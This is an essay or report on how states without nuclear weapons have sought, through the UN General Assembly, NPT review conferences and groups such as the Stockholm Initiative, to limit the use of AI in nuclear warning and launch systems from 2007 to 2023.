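# Non-nuclear-armed states and the regulation of AI risks to nuclear stability

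## The states, the forums and the ways AI could raise nuclear risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering the military systems that warn of a nuclear attack, inform leaders about it and carry their orders to launch. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The others would suffer if one of the nine went to war by mistake, and since the early 2020s many of them have asked for limits on what AI may do in these systems. They have made these requests at the United Nations General Assembly and at meetings of two treaties on nuclear weapons. The outcome of a request depends heavily on which states take part in the forum and how it makes decisions.

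The underlying worry is that AI could weaken strategic stability, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first. A government may decide to strike first, for example because it believes an attack on it is imminent and sees a first strike as its best option. War may also start from an error, such as a malfunctioning sensor or a conventional strike that happens to damage an opponent's nuclear forces. AI could contribute in either case, though its advocates think it could also prevent some of the errors.

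### Who has the weapons and who relies on them

The nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles at high alert matter more for the risk of war by mistake, because crews could launch them within minutes. Nearly all of these belonged to Russia and the United States, and a few to France and the United Kingdom. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, though it may now deploy a small number.

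The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty commits all parties, especially the five, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the legal effect of this is disputed, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties. States at an NPT meeting can therefore press the five governments directly about their nuclear forces, but have little influence over the other four.

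Some non-nuclear-armed states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. These umbrella states include Germany, most other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, all of which rely on the United States. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine offers similar protection to Belarus. Membership of the group changes. Tytti Erästö, a SIPRI researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy had changed drastically in Finland and Sweden, once non-aligned supporters of disarmament, after Russia invaded Ukraine and they joined NATO. Umbrella states have reason to fear an accidental nuclear war but also reason not to embarrass their protector, so their votes are harder to predict than those of Mexico or Austria.

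The large majority of non-nuclear-armed states have no such protection. Some work in standing groups, such as the Non-Aligned Movement or the New Agenda Coalition. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have used the New Agenda Coalition since 1998 to press for disarmament within the NPT.

### How the forums decide

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Force of the result |
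|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review conferences and their preparatory committees | The 191 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Consensus | Political commitments |
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Recommendations |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | 74 parties in April 2026, none of them nuclear-armed | The parties decide among themselves | Binding on the parties only |
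| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Consensus | Draft treaties, which bind the states that later join them |

An NPT review conference meets for four weeks about every five years, after preparatory committees in each of the three preceding years. Three main committees discuss disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the conference president assembles a final document from their drafts. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, notes in *NPT Review Conference 2026* that consensus effectively gives each state a veto. By the institute's count, only five of the ten conferences between 1975 and 2022 adopted an outcome, and the 2026 conference also failed to adopt one. A proposal on AI can fail in this forum for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2022, Russia blocked consensus because it objected to draft language touching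 on its war in Ukraine.

Each autumn the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions and sends those it approves to the full Assembly for a second vote. Every state has one vote and abstentions do not count towards the total, so the non-nuclear-armed states can win whenever enough of them agree. Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, passed this way in December 2025, although four nuclear-weapon states voted against it. The resolution placed no legal duty on those four, because Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations.

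The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, legally bars its parties from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it does not bind any of them.

The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, would be the natural place to negotiate a treaty with the nuclear-armed states. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it remains deadlocked, and by April its 2026 session had not even agreed on a programme of work. Because a single nuclear-armed state can block proposals in the two forums that work by consensus, non-nuclear-armed states have their best chance of success in the forum whose decisions are not binding.

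### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit orders. The United States has published far more about its NC3 than the other eight nuclear-armed states, so it is the example here. American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

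Warning begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the heat of a missile launch. Ground radars then track the missiles in flight. A central system combines the satellite and radar data and assesses whether an attack is under way. It follows the principle of dual phenomenology, the US military's term for drawing on two independent sources that detect different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one should not be mistaken for an attack.

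If the assessment points to an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They describe what is coming and the possible responses. The president alone decides. As the Congressional Research Service explains in a companion paper on launch authority, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president can choose a prepared plan from a case that an aide always carries nearby or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, to prepare another. Personal codes prove that the order is genuine. The order then goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and on through hardened satellites and relay aircraft to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

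A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half as long. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. India instead assigns the decision to a political council under its prime minister, China may require a collective decision, and France does not plan to launch on warning alone.

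AI could enter this sequence in four places, and in none of them does a machine have to take the final decision.

- **Early warning.** A trained model could help to tell a missile's heat from reflected sunlight, or a warhead from debris.
- **Intelligence analysis.** Software could search satellite images and intercepted signals for signs that an opponent is preparing to attack. Its findings would colour the way officers read a later alarm.
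- **Decision support.** SIPRI distinguishes systems that organise information for a commander, systems that predict what an opponent will do and systems that recommend a response.
- **Communications.** AI could route messages around damaged links or look for intruders in the network. The US Congress had communications in view when it declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities. A forged order, or a genuine one that the system rejected, would do its harm after all the human deliberation was over.

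It is hard to establish how much of this has already happened, because all nine nuclear-armed states keep their NC3 systems secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, now contributes to many of these systems. The current assumption is that it is used mainly for supporting tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority.

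Statements by American commanders suggest that the use is growing. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified about opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted in Saalman, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, 2026). His wording implies that adoption was still incomplete. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for interpreting large streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group. Correll's statement describes something closer to intelligence analysis than to maintenance, though it does not place AI in the warning chain.

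The evidence on China and India is more limited. Saalman concluded, largely from technical, media and industry reports, that China has put AI-enabled functions into radars and early-warning platforms. The Indian defence ministry's 2022 catalogue of military AI projects does not contain the word "nuclear". Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once deployed, but it is a delivery system, so outsiders can learn little from it about Russian warning systems.

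### False warnings, trust and time

Researchers and diplomats describe four ways AI could make nuclear use more likely: false or corrupted outputs, excessive trust in machine advice, shorter decision time, and better tracking of an opponent's missiles and submarines.

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and nobody has examples of a real nuclear missile attack. Developers have to use tests, exercises and simulations instead, and a model that performs well on those may fail when conditions differ. An opponent can also break into the system or feed it misleading data. SIPRI adds a distinction that seems to merit more attention than it gets: software can predict very well where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines its path, but it is much worse at inferring intentions from actions. In a crisis, leaders most want to know their opponent's intentions.

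A machine's errors do less damage if people doubt its output. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it false. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, makes this kind of judgement less likely. It is older than AI, but newer systems may strengthen it because their reasoning is harder to inspect and their fluent answers can lead people to overestimate them. Even when a system's logic is well understood, an officer may not have time to check its output.

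AI is supposed to give leaders more time. Some Chinese scholars have argued that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when governments cannot guess each other's intentions, and that AI could make early warning more reliable. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, also granted in New York in November 2026 that AI could identify threats more accurately. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports his concern that the speed of processing would shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis. AI could have both effects. A warning that arrives two minutes sooner helps a president who uses the two minutes to think, but the gain disappears if the opponent's forces also move faster or if procedures bring the decision forward.

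The danger also depends on whether a state plans to launch before the attacking warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts disagree about this option. Some say it could turn a false alarm into a war, and note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Others reply that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

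An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, helps to judge how much an alarm should count. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out at one false alarm in about 27 years. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

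P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1 per cent. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The system is accurate by ordinary standards, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because attacks are so much rarer than errors.

An officer with a few minutes to check the alarm can improve these odds only with independent evidence. If a second sensor has the same error rates and its faults are unrelated to those of the first, an alarm from both is genuine about 99 per cent of the time. This is the argument for dual phenomenology. But suppose that one AI model processes both streams, and that one in every 100 false alarms from the first sensor now comes with a false alarm from the second. The figure then drops to about 50 per cent, and the officer may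 have no way of learning in time that the two alarms share a cause.

The starting estimate of how likely an attack is matters just as much. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack that day might be one in 1,000, and a single alarm from the original system would then be genuine about 91 per cent of the time. An intelligence tool that exaggerated an opponent's preparations could therefore make a false alarm look convincing, even if the warning system itself had not changed.

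AI could also improve the odds. If it cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from the original 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. That would improve safety, since there would be far fewer false alarms to survive. But the officer on duty would have to judge an alarm that was about as likely to be false as real, with no experience of a false alarm to draw on.

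### Tracking missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack. Mobile missile launchers and submarines provide that ability mainly by being hard to find, and AI is good at finding things in large amounts of sensor data. If a government believes an opponent can locate and destroy its forces, it has a reason to use them early in a crisis, and the opponent may be tempted to attack them first.

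Governments and their advisers in both China and the United States take this seriously. Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, argued in 2018 that AI could cause trouble just by weakening confidence in a retaliatory force, even if it could not destroy that force. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased Chinese and Russian concern. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, raised a similar concern about American submarines and suggested exploring road-mobile missiles as a supplement. Saalman summarises both documents.

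SIPRI is more cautious about the near term. A disarming strike would still need large forces to hit submarines, silo fields and scattered airbases, and the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably remain survivable. Smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may be more exposed. I­n my­ view of the evidence­

 the belief matters more than the capability here, because a government that wrongly thinks its forces are vulnerable has the same reason to launch early as one that is right.

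This route hardly involves NC3. The software that finds a launcher belongs to conventional surveillance and strike forces, so a rule that reserves the launch decision for humans would not cover it. Conventional and nuclear systems also overlap. US early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both kinds of attack, so a cyberattack meant to blind them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. States that want to regulate AI in this field must therefore decide how far beyond the launch decision their rules should extend. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally agree on keeping human control over nuclear decisions but have no common definition of that control.

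### Why states without the weapons claim a say

The effects of a nuclear war would cross borders. Fallout drifts with the wind, and soot from burning cities could dim sunlight and reduce harvests in countries far from the fighting. SIPRI assesses that even a limited exchange would probably have devastating humanitarian and environmental effects worldwide. The scale of these effects is less certain. In 2024 the UN General Assembly, on the initiative of Ireland and New Zealand, set up an independent scientific panel to study them, the first such UN study since 1988. The panel is expected to report in 2027.

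Non-nuclear-armed states would bear these effects without having any part in the decision. Even allies have no assured role. The US Department of Defense writes that a president "may consult with U.S. allies", depending on the crisis, but a president with less than 10 minutes to decide may well not. There is no provision for consulting Mexico or Kiribati. Such states can influence the decision only years beforehand, while governments are still settling what the machines may do and how quickly anyone must respond to them.

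## From lowering alert levels to emerging technologies, 2007–2022

Non-nuclear-armed states tried to slow nuclear decisions well before they worked on AI. In October 2007 Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland, which later called themselves the De-alerting Group, asked the UN General Assembly to call for lower alert levels. De-alerting a weapon means lengthening the time needed to launch it, for instance by storing the warhead away from the missile. This makes false alarms less dangerous whatever their cause, because a crew that needs days to prepare a missile cannot fire it within minutes of a faulty warning.

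### The vote on alert levels

In its draft resolution, *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* (2007), the group called for "further practical steps" towards taking all nuclear weapons off high alert and asked states to report their progress to the Assembly. It set no deadline and singled out no country. Its reason was that several thousand weapons were still ready for launch within minutes, which made accidental use more likely.

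The United States objected to an early version of the resolution. In a speech on 9 October, its ambassador, Christina Rocca, denied that American forces had ever been on "hair-trigger alert". New Zealand, which had conceived the resolution, then changed the phrase to "high alert status", according to Boese's *Arms Control Today* article *Nuclear Weapons Alert Status Debated*. The change did not win over the United States. President George W. Bush had himself used the term "hair-trigger" in 2000, when as a candidate he wanted to take as many weapons as possible off such alert.

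On 1 November the First Committee approved the draft by 124 votes to 3, with 34 abstentions. The United Nations reported that the full Assembly later adopted it by 139 to 3, with 36 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States cast the three votes against. India and Pakistan voted for the draft in the committee, China and Israel abstained, and Russia and North Korea did not vote.

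*Concerned About High-Alert Status of Nuclear Weapons* (United Nations, 2007) summarises how most of these governments explained their positions. The American delegate rejected the premise that current alert levels made nuclear use more likely. He said the United States did not rely on launch on warning and had multiple safeguards against accidental launch, but had to keep some forces ready to protect itself and its allies. The British delegate also rejected the premise, said British weapons were not on high alert, and was more concerned about the number of nuclear weapons in the world and their spread. France had already lowered its readiness and would not go further. China thought it more realistic for all nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as only China had done. Pakistan supported the resolution but insisted that any reduction be reciprocal.

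Outsiders contested the American position. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who ran a Washington research institute, argued that US forces remained set up to launch on warning, with land-based missiles able to leave their silos in one to two minutes. Strategic Command replied that only 450 land-based missiles and a few submarines were on daily alert, and that they would be launched before the attacking warheads landed only if the president ordered it. The two accounts were largely compatible. The United States did not have to launch on warning, but it kept the ability to, and that ability worried the sponsors.

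Umbrella states had different concerns. Australia supported the steps in the draft but abstained, saying that they had to promote stability and that there was no consensus on this. Canada also abstained. Its delegate wanted lower readiness and had voted for another resolution that called for it, but described deterrence as fundamental to NATO's policy. Cuba voted in favour but complained that the sponsors had not stated clearly enough, as it had asked them to, that lower alert levels could not replace the elimination of nuclear weapons.

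The resolution passed by a large majority, but no state visibly changed its forces. By 2015, the group had gained a sixth member, Malaysia, and its paper *Taking action on de-alerting at the 2015 Review Conference* (2015) still noted a significant number of weapons on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert today still belong to the United States, which voted against the resolution, and Russia, which did not vote.

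### A plan, and three conferences about consequences

The same states also pressed their case within the NPT, where the five nuclear-weapon states had already made promises. In 2000 the five agreed to pursue "concrete agreed measures" to lower the readiness of their weapons. Ten years later the parties adopted a 64-point action plan by consensus. Action 5 of that plan called on the five to "promptly engage" on seven matters. Three of them concern war by mistake:

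- discussing policies that could prevent nuclear use and lessen the danger of nuclear war
- considering "the legitimate interest of non-nuclear-weapon States" in lower operational readiness
- reducing the risk of accidental use.

This was a retreat on alert levels, since the five had earlier agreed to pursue measures and now had only to consider an interest. But the phrase about a legitimate interest has proved useful to the states without nuclear weapons. By accepting it, the five conceded that the readiness of their missiles is a legitimate concern for other states. The same would seem to hold for software that advises a president on whether to fire them.

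The five were to report on action 5 in 2014, and the 2015 review conference was to decide what came next. That conference failed, largely over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. According to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, the Canadian, British and American delegations blocked consensus. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the 2010 plan is therefore still the last set of substantive commitments that NPT parties have agreed on. Diplomats who want the parties to address AI have to build on a text written before AI was on the agenda.

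Meanwhile, many non-nuclear-armed states had begun to make a second argument. The 2010 conference had expressed deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Norway, Mexico and Austria took up the theme at conferences in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. Delegates discussed what a nuclear detonation would do to people and the environment, and how an accident, human error or a cyberattack on a command network might cause one unintentionally.

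At these meetings such states spoke as potential victims, which let them object equally to the American, Indian or North Korean arsenal, whereas in NPT meetings they had mostly asked the five nuclear-weapon states to keep a promise. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, traces the TPNW of 2017 to these meetings and to the failure of the 2015 NPT review conference. The UN also took up the concern with accidents. In 2016 a General Assembly working group listed measures against "accidental, mistaken, unauthorized or intentional" detonations, and several governments reused the list in 2022.

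### Technology enters the proposals

By the end of the decade, diplomats were worried about new technology but unsure where to discuss it, as King's College London's *Remaining relevant* (2020) recorded. Germany approached the problem through arms control in general. It held a conference in Berlin in 2019, and another in 2020, on what new military technologies meant for existing agreements. The proposals that directly concerned nuclear weapons came from groups of states within the NPT.

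Sweden had brought together one of these groups, the Stockholm Initiative, in 2019. Its ministers met in Berlin on 25 February 2020 and adopted *Stepping Stones for Advancing Nuclear Disarmament*, a list of 22 modest measures. Fifteen countries put their names to it: Argentina, Canada, Finland, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Seven of them were umbrella states at the time.

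The ministers asked nuclear-armed states to hold a structured dialogue on nuclear risks, covering longer decision times in a crisis and ways to minimise vulnerabilities "emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats, e.g. on command and control". The request does not name AI, though AI is plainly a disruptive technology. Unusually for an NPT paper, the request went to "Nuclear Possessor States" as well as the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, so it included India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A separate item asked the five to address the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems.

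*The Stepping Stones Approach to Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy* (2021), published by BASIC, a British research organisation that worked on the approach, explains the thinking behind such a list. Governments had already agreed on a programme of disarmament, but it had stalled, and small practical steps were meant to let non-nuclear-armed states steer the agenda again. In her *Stockholm Initiative statement at the tenth NPT Review Conference*, the Swedish foreign minister Ann Linde named another 24 NPT parties that had aligned themselves with the list by August 2022. British diplomats had also welcomed the initiative by then.

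The group then wrote a more detailed paper for the tenth review conference, which the pandemic delayed from 2020 to August 2022. The July 2021 version (Stockholm Initiative, 2021) had the support of 21 states. The final version, *A nuclear risk reduction package* (Stockholm Initiative, 2022), had the support of 31, including 16 umbrella states. It mentions AI twice, while the group's earlier paper had not mentioned it at all.

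First, the sponsors wanted the conference to encourage the five to work together, perhaps in a working group, on keeping new technologies, including cyber tools, artificial intelligence and machine learning, from creating or worsening nuclear risks. They also wanted the five to consider how some technologies might reduce risks, an early acknowledgement that AI in warning systems could help as well as harm. Second, they wanted all states to encourage research on how AI and cyberattacks might affect nuclear risk.

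Most of the other proposals concerned procedure. The sponsors wanted to make risk reduction a standing item at NPT meetings, with one co-facilitator from a nuclear-weapon state and one from a non-nuclear-weapon state, who would lead discussions between meetings and report back. They also raised the possibility of a UN expert group on risk reduction. On AI, they asked the five nuclear-weapon states only to study and discuss the issue. Governments that did not know which nuclear systems contained AI may not have been able to ask for more in 2021 or 2022, but the five could comply without changing any of those systems.

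The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative shares some members with this group. Seven of its twelve members are umbrella states: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland and Turkey. The other five are Chile, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. It had submitted a two-page paper on alert levels in 2019. Its *Recommendations for consideration by the tenth Review Conference of the Parties* (2021) listed "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cybercapacities" as an area for further work, alongside de-alerting, hotlines and data exchange. This wording is vaguer than the Stockholm text, and the group took up AI by name in a paper for the 2026 conference. But states inside the nuclear umbrella, such as Germany and Japan, had agreed on the wording with states outside it, such as Mexico and Nigeria.

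Austria, Mexico and fifteen other states, none of them in NATO, wrote the most demanding of these papers, *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022). They drew heavily on the UN working group of 2016. They said that automation had increased the potential for error and rapid escalation, and that cyberattacks on command and early-warning networks were a growing danger. They thought luck, more than control procedures, had prevented disaster on several past occasions.

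The sponsors asked for much more than dialogue. They wanted states with nuclear weapons to agree to stop relying on launch on warning, stand down their high-alert forces in phases, and begin work on a formal agreement to lower alert levels, with measurable steps and a timetable. They also wanted these states to protect command systems from cyberthreats and avoid installations that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The sponsors proposed no measure specific to AI. For automation, they in effect repeated the De-alerting Group's 2007 proposal to give people more time.

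### The 2022 conference and its draft

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative had encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to declare jointly that a nuclear war cannot be won and should not be fought. Their leaders did so on 3 January 2022, in words close to those Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used in 1985. Other governments can claim only part of the credit, because the American and Russian presidents had already reaffirmed the principle in June 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the joint statement. Paul and Ingram (2023), in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads*, still called the statement a watershed moment, but found that it was losing its meaning for many observers.

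The review conference opened on 1 August 2022, and its working body on disarmament produced a first set of commitments on 12 August, the NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022). The draft's wording on disruptive technologies and cyber capacities was nearly identical to that in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's paper, as was its commitment to investigate "operational uncertainties" and "pathways to nuclear use". The chair had added a stronger commitment that the five nuclear-weapon states would also avoid any action with these technologies that could increase nuclear risks. Read literally, this would have ruled out putting an unreliable AI model into an early-warning system.

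It did not last. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, asked the Finnish ambassador Jarmo Viinanen to lead closed talks on the disputed passages among a smaller group of states at Finland's mission. Some delegations criticised the arrangement as neither inclusive nor transparent. The NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), the text that went to the last day of the conference, differed from the first draft in several respects.

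| Subject | What the nuclear-weapon states would do: draft of 12 August | What they would do: draft of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Understand and minimise vulnerabilities; avoid actions that could increase nuclear risks | Intensify dialogue on the potential implications of emerging technologies |
| Alert levels | Reduce the operational status of their weapons | Keep weapons at the lowest possible alert levels |
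| Decision time | No separate commitment | Maintain and develop procedures that give more time for decisions |
| First use | Adopt doctrines of no first use or sole purpose | No commitment |
| National reports | At every preparatory session and review conference | Twice in each review cycle |

The change on technology replaced a limit on states' conduct with a topic for discussion. The change on alert levels is subtler. A state that promises to reduce readiness has to act, but one that promises to keep readiness as low as possible can judge for itself what is possible, and may decide it already complies. Both sets of risk-reduction commitments in the later draft were also made "without prejudice to national security". The one improvement was the line on decision time, which directly addresses the fear that faster machines will rush leaders into decisions.

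In *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a SIPRI account of the negotiations, Wan cites analysts who attribute other deletions to particular governments. Reportedly, France would not accept discussion of no first use, the United Kingdom would not accept unconditional assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and China would not accept a moratorium on producing material for bombs. Wan does not report who weakened the passage on technology.

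Even so, the final draft would have been the first agreed NPT text to commit the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss emerging technologies with each other and with non-nuclear-weapon states. Most delegations were ready to accept it. Austria and the Philippines were disappointed with the disarmament sections, and the New Agenda Coalition would have joined the consensus only "reluctantly", but none of them said it would block the document.

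Russia blocked the draft on the last day of the conference because of its passages on Ukraine. The draft expressed grave concern about military activities around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and about the Ukrainian authorities' loss of control there. It also recalled the security assurances that Ukraine received in 1994 for giving up the Soviet weapons on its territory. None of these passages named Russia, but the Russian delegation called parts of the text "blatantly political" and asked for amendments, which the other parties would not accept. As a result, the commitments on technology, alert levels and decision time were not adopted either. Russia's delegate said, correctly, that many others were unhappy with the text, but they had been prepared to accept it.

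### Risk reduction or disarmament

The failed draft also described risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament", a statement that non-nuclear-armed states had needed for their own purposes. It reflected a disagreement that had been visible since Cuba's complaint in 2007.

Many states feared that the new attention to risk was a distraction from disarmament. They had given up nuclear weapons in return for a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would disarm, but the five were modernising their arsenals. If a review conference produced hotlines and dialogues, the five could present these as progress and keep their weapons. At the end of the 2022 conference, the Non-Aligned Movement asked instead for "concrete, measurable, timebound actions" on disarmament, and the New Agenda Coalition regretted that the draft had no benchmarks for judging the five.

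Another worry was that a government that handled its nuclear weapons with evident care might start to look like their rightful owner. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave this worry some substance when they described themselves to the conference as "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons. Austria, Mexico and their co-sponsors guarded against it in their own paper on risk, writing that support for safety measures did not imply support for "any possession or use of nuclear weapons" and that the danger would remain as long as the weapons existed.

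The Stockholm Initiative answered that the danger exists now. Its members agreed that eliminating nuclear weapons was the best way to end nuclear risk, but they called risk reduction a "necessary interim measure" because of the harm a single detonation would do. In their view, risk reduction was part of disarmament and could advance it, so governments did not have to choose between the two. Lower alert levels are the best example, since they make an accident less likely and also reduce the role of nuclear weapons in daily military planning.

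The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative looked for wording that both sides could accept. Its members wrote that risk reduction "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons" and is no substitute for disarmament. The disarmament committee copied this almost word for word into its draft of 16 August (NPT Review Conference, 2022). The final draft replaced the statement about legitimacy with the weaker sentence about substitutes and prerequisites.

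The two camps were closer than their rhetoric suggests. Kazakhstan and Thailand put their names to both the Stockholm paper and the Austrian and Mexican one. Neither camp opposed reducing risk, and the sceptics' list of measures was longer and stricter. They disagreed about what the measures should constrain. Most of the Stockholm group's requests concerned how nuclear-weapon states talk to each other and to everyone else. An umbrella state can support such requests without weakening the forces that protect it. Austria and Mexico, which had no such protection, wanted to change the forces themselves.

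The 2022 draft gives the sceptics some support. It listed risk measures in detail, but by Wan's account its only tangible commitment on disarmament was that Russia and the United States would negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The draft does not show, however, that risk reduction displaced disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states defended their red lines on disarmament and also weakened the text on risk, and nothing in the record suggests that they would have offered more disarmament if risk measures such as hotlines had not been discussed. A state worried about a false alarm in the near future had little to gain by waiting for disarmament before seeking such measures.

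Neither side had yet made a definite demand on AI. The Stockholm group wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to study it, while Austria, Mexico and their partners wanted leaders to have more time to decide, regardless of how AI was used. None of these papers asked that a human make the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made that pledge themselves in a paper for the same conference.

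## How the pledge of human control spread, 2022–2026

France, the United Kingdom and the United States published their pledge of human control three days before the 2022 review conference opened. Over the next four years, diplomats added it to an American declaration and later removed it. They included it at a summit in Seoul but left it out at the next one. China and the United States separately agreed on a shorter version. The wording matters because some versions cover much more of the path from sensor to launch order than others.

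### Three governments make a promise

The pledge is one of nine items on risk reduction in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper that the three governments submitted on 29 July. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ...", and described this as consistent with "long-standing policy". No other state signed the paper, which does not mention AI.

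The wording is broad in that it covers all four places where AI could enter the American sequence. "Informing" includes everything that shapes a president's decision, and "executing" includes the communications that carry the order.

The pledge is also limited to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions those are. The word "sovereign" emphasizes that the decision belongs to the state with the weapons. The three states presented the pledge as existing policy, so they did not commit to changing anything.

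The paper also does not define "control". Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data and indicates that an attack is under way, and an officer has one minute to confirm the warning before it goes to the president. The officer is involved, but whether the officer is in control depends on whether anyone could find an error in a minute, and the three governments gave no test for deciding this.

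In the same list, the three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, think the two promises together suggest a need for some self-restraint in adopting AI, and for backup measures. That is a fair reading, though neither promise names a use of AI that the governments would forgo. They had offered the list for the review conference to endorse, but the conference adopted nothing, so the pledge remained theirs alone.

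### The American declaration and its missing clause

The United States tried to extend the pledge to all states. On 16 February 2023, the State Department published a political declaration on military AI, a list of non-binding practices. One began "States should maintain human control and involvement", and the rest of the sentence repeated the 2022 wording. The Washington Examiner, in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, called the clause a central proposal of the declaration. But no other government publicly signed this version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024).

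American diplomats then negotiated a text that other states would accept. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Later that month the South China Morning Post put the number at 45, with China absent, and by November 2024 it had reached 58. None of the text's ten measures refers to nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the text.

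Depp says the change came about because many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Under Secretary Jenkins, the American official in charge, gave a vaguer explanation at the launch on 13 November. According to Su and colleagues, her remarks indicated that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion".

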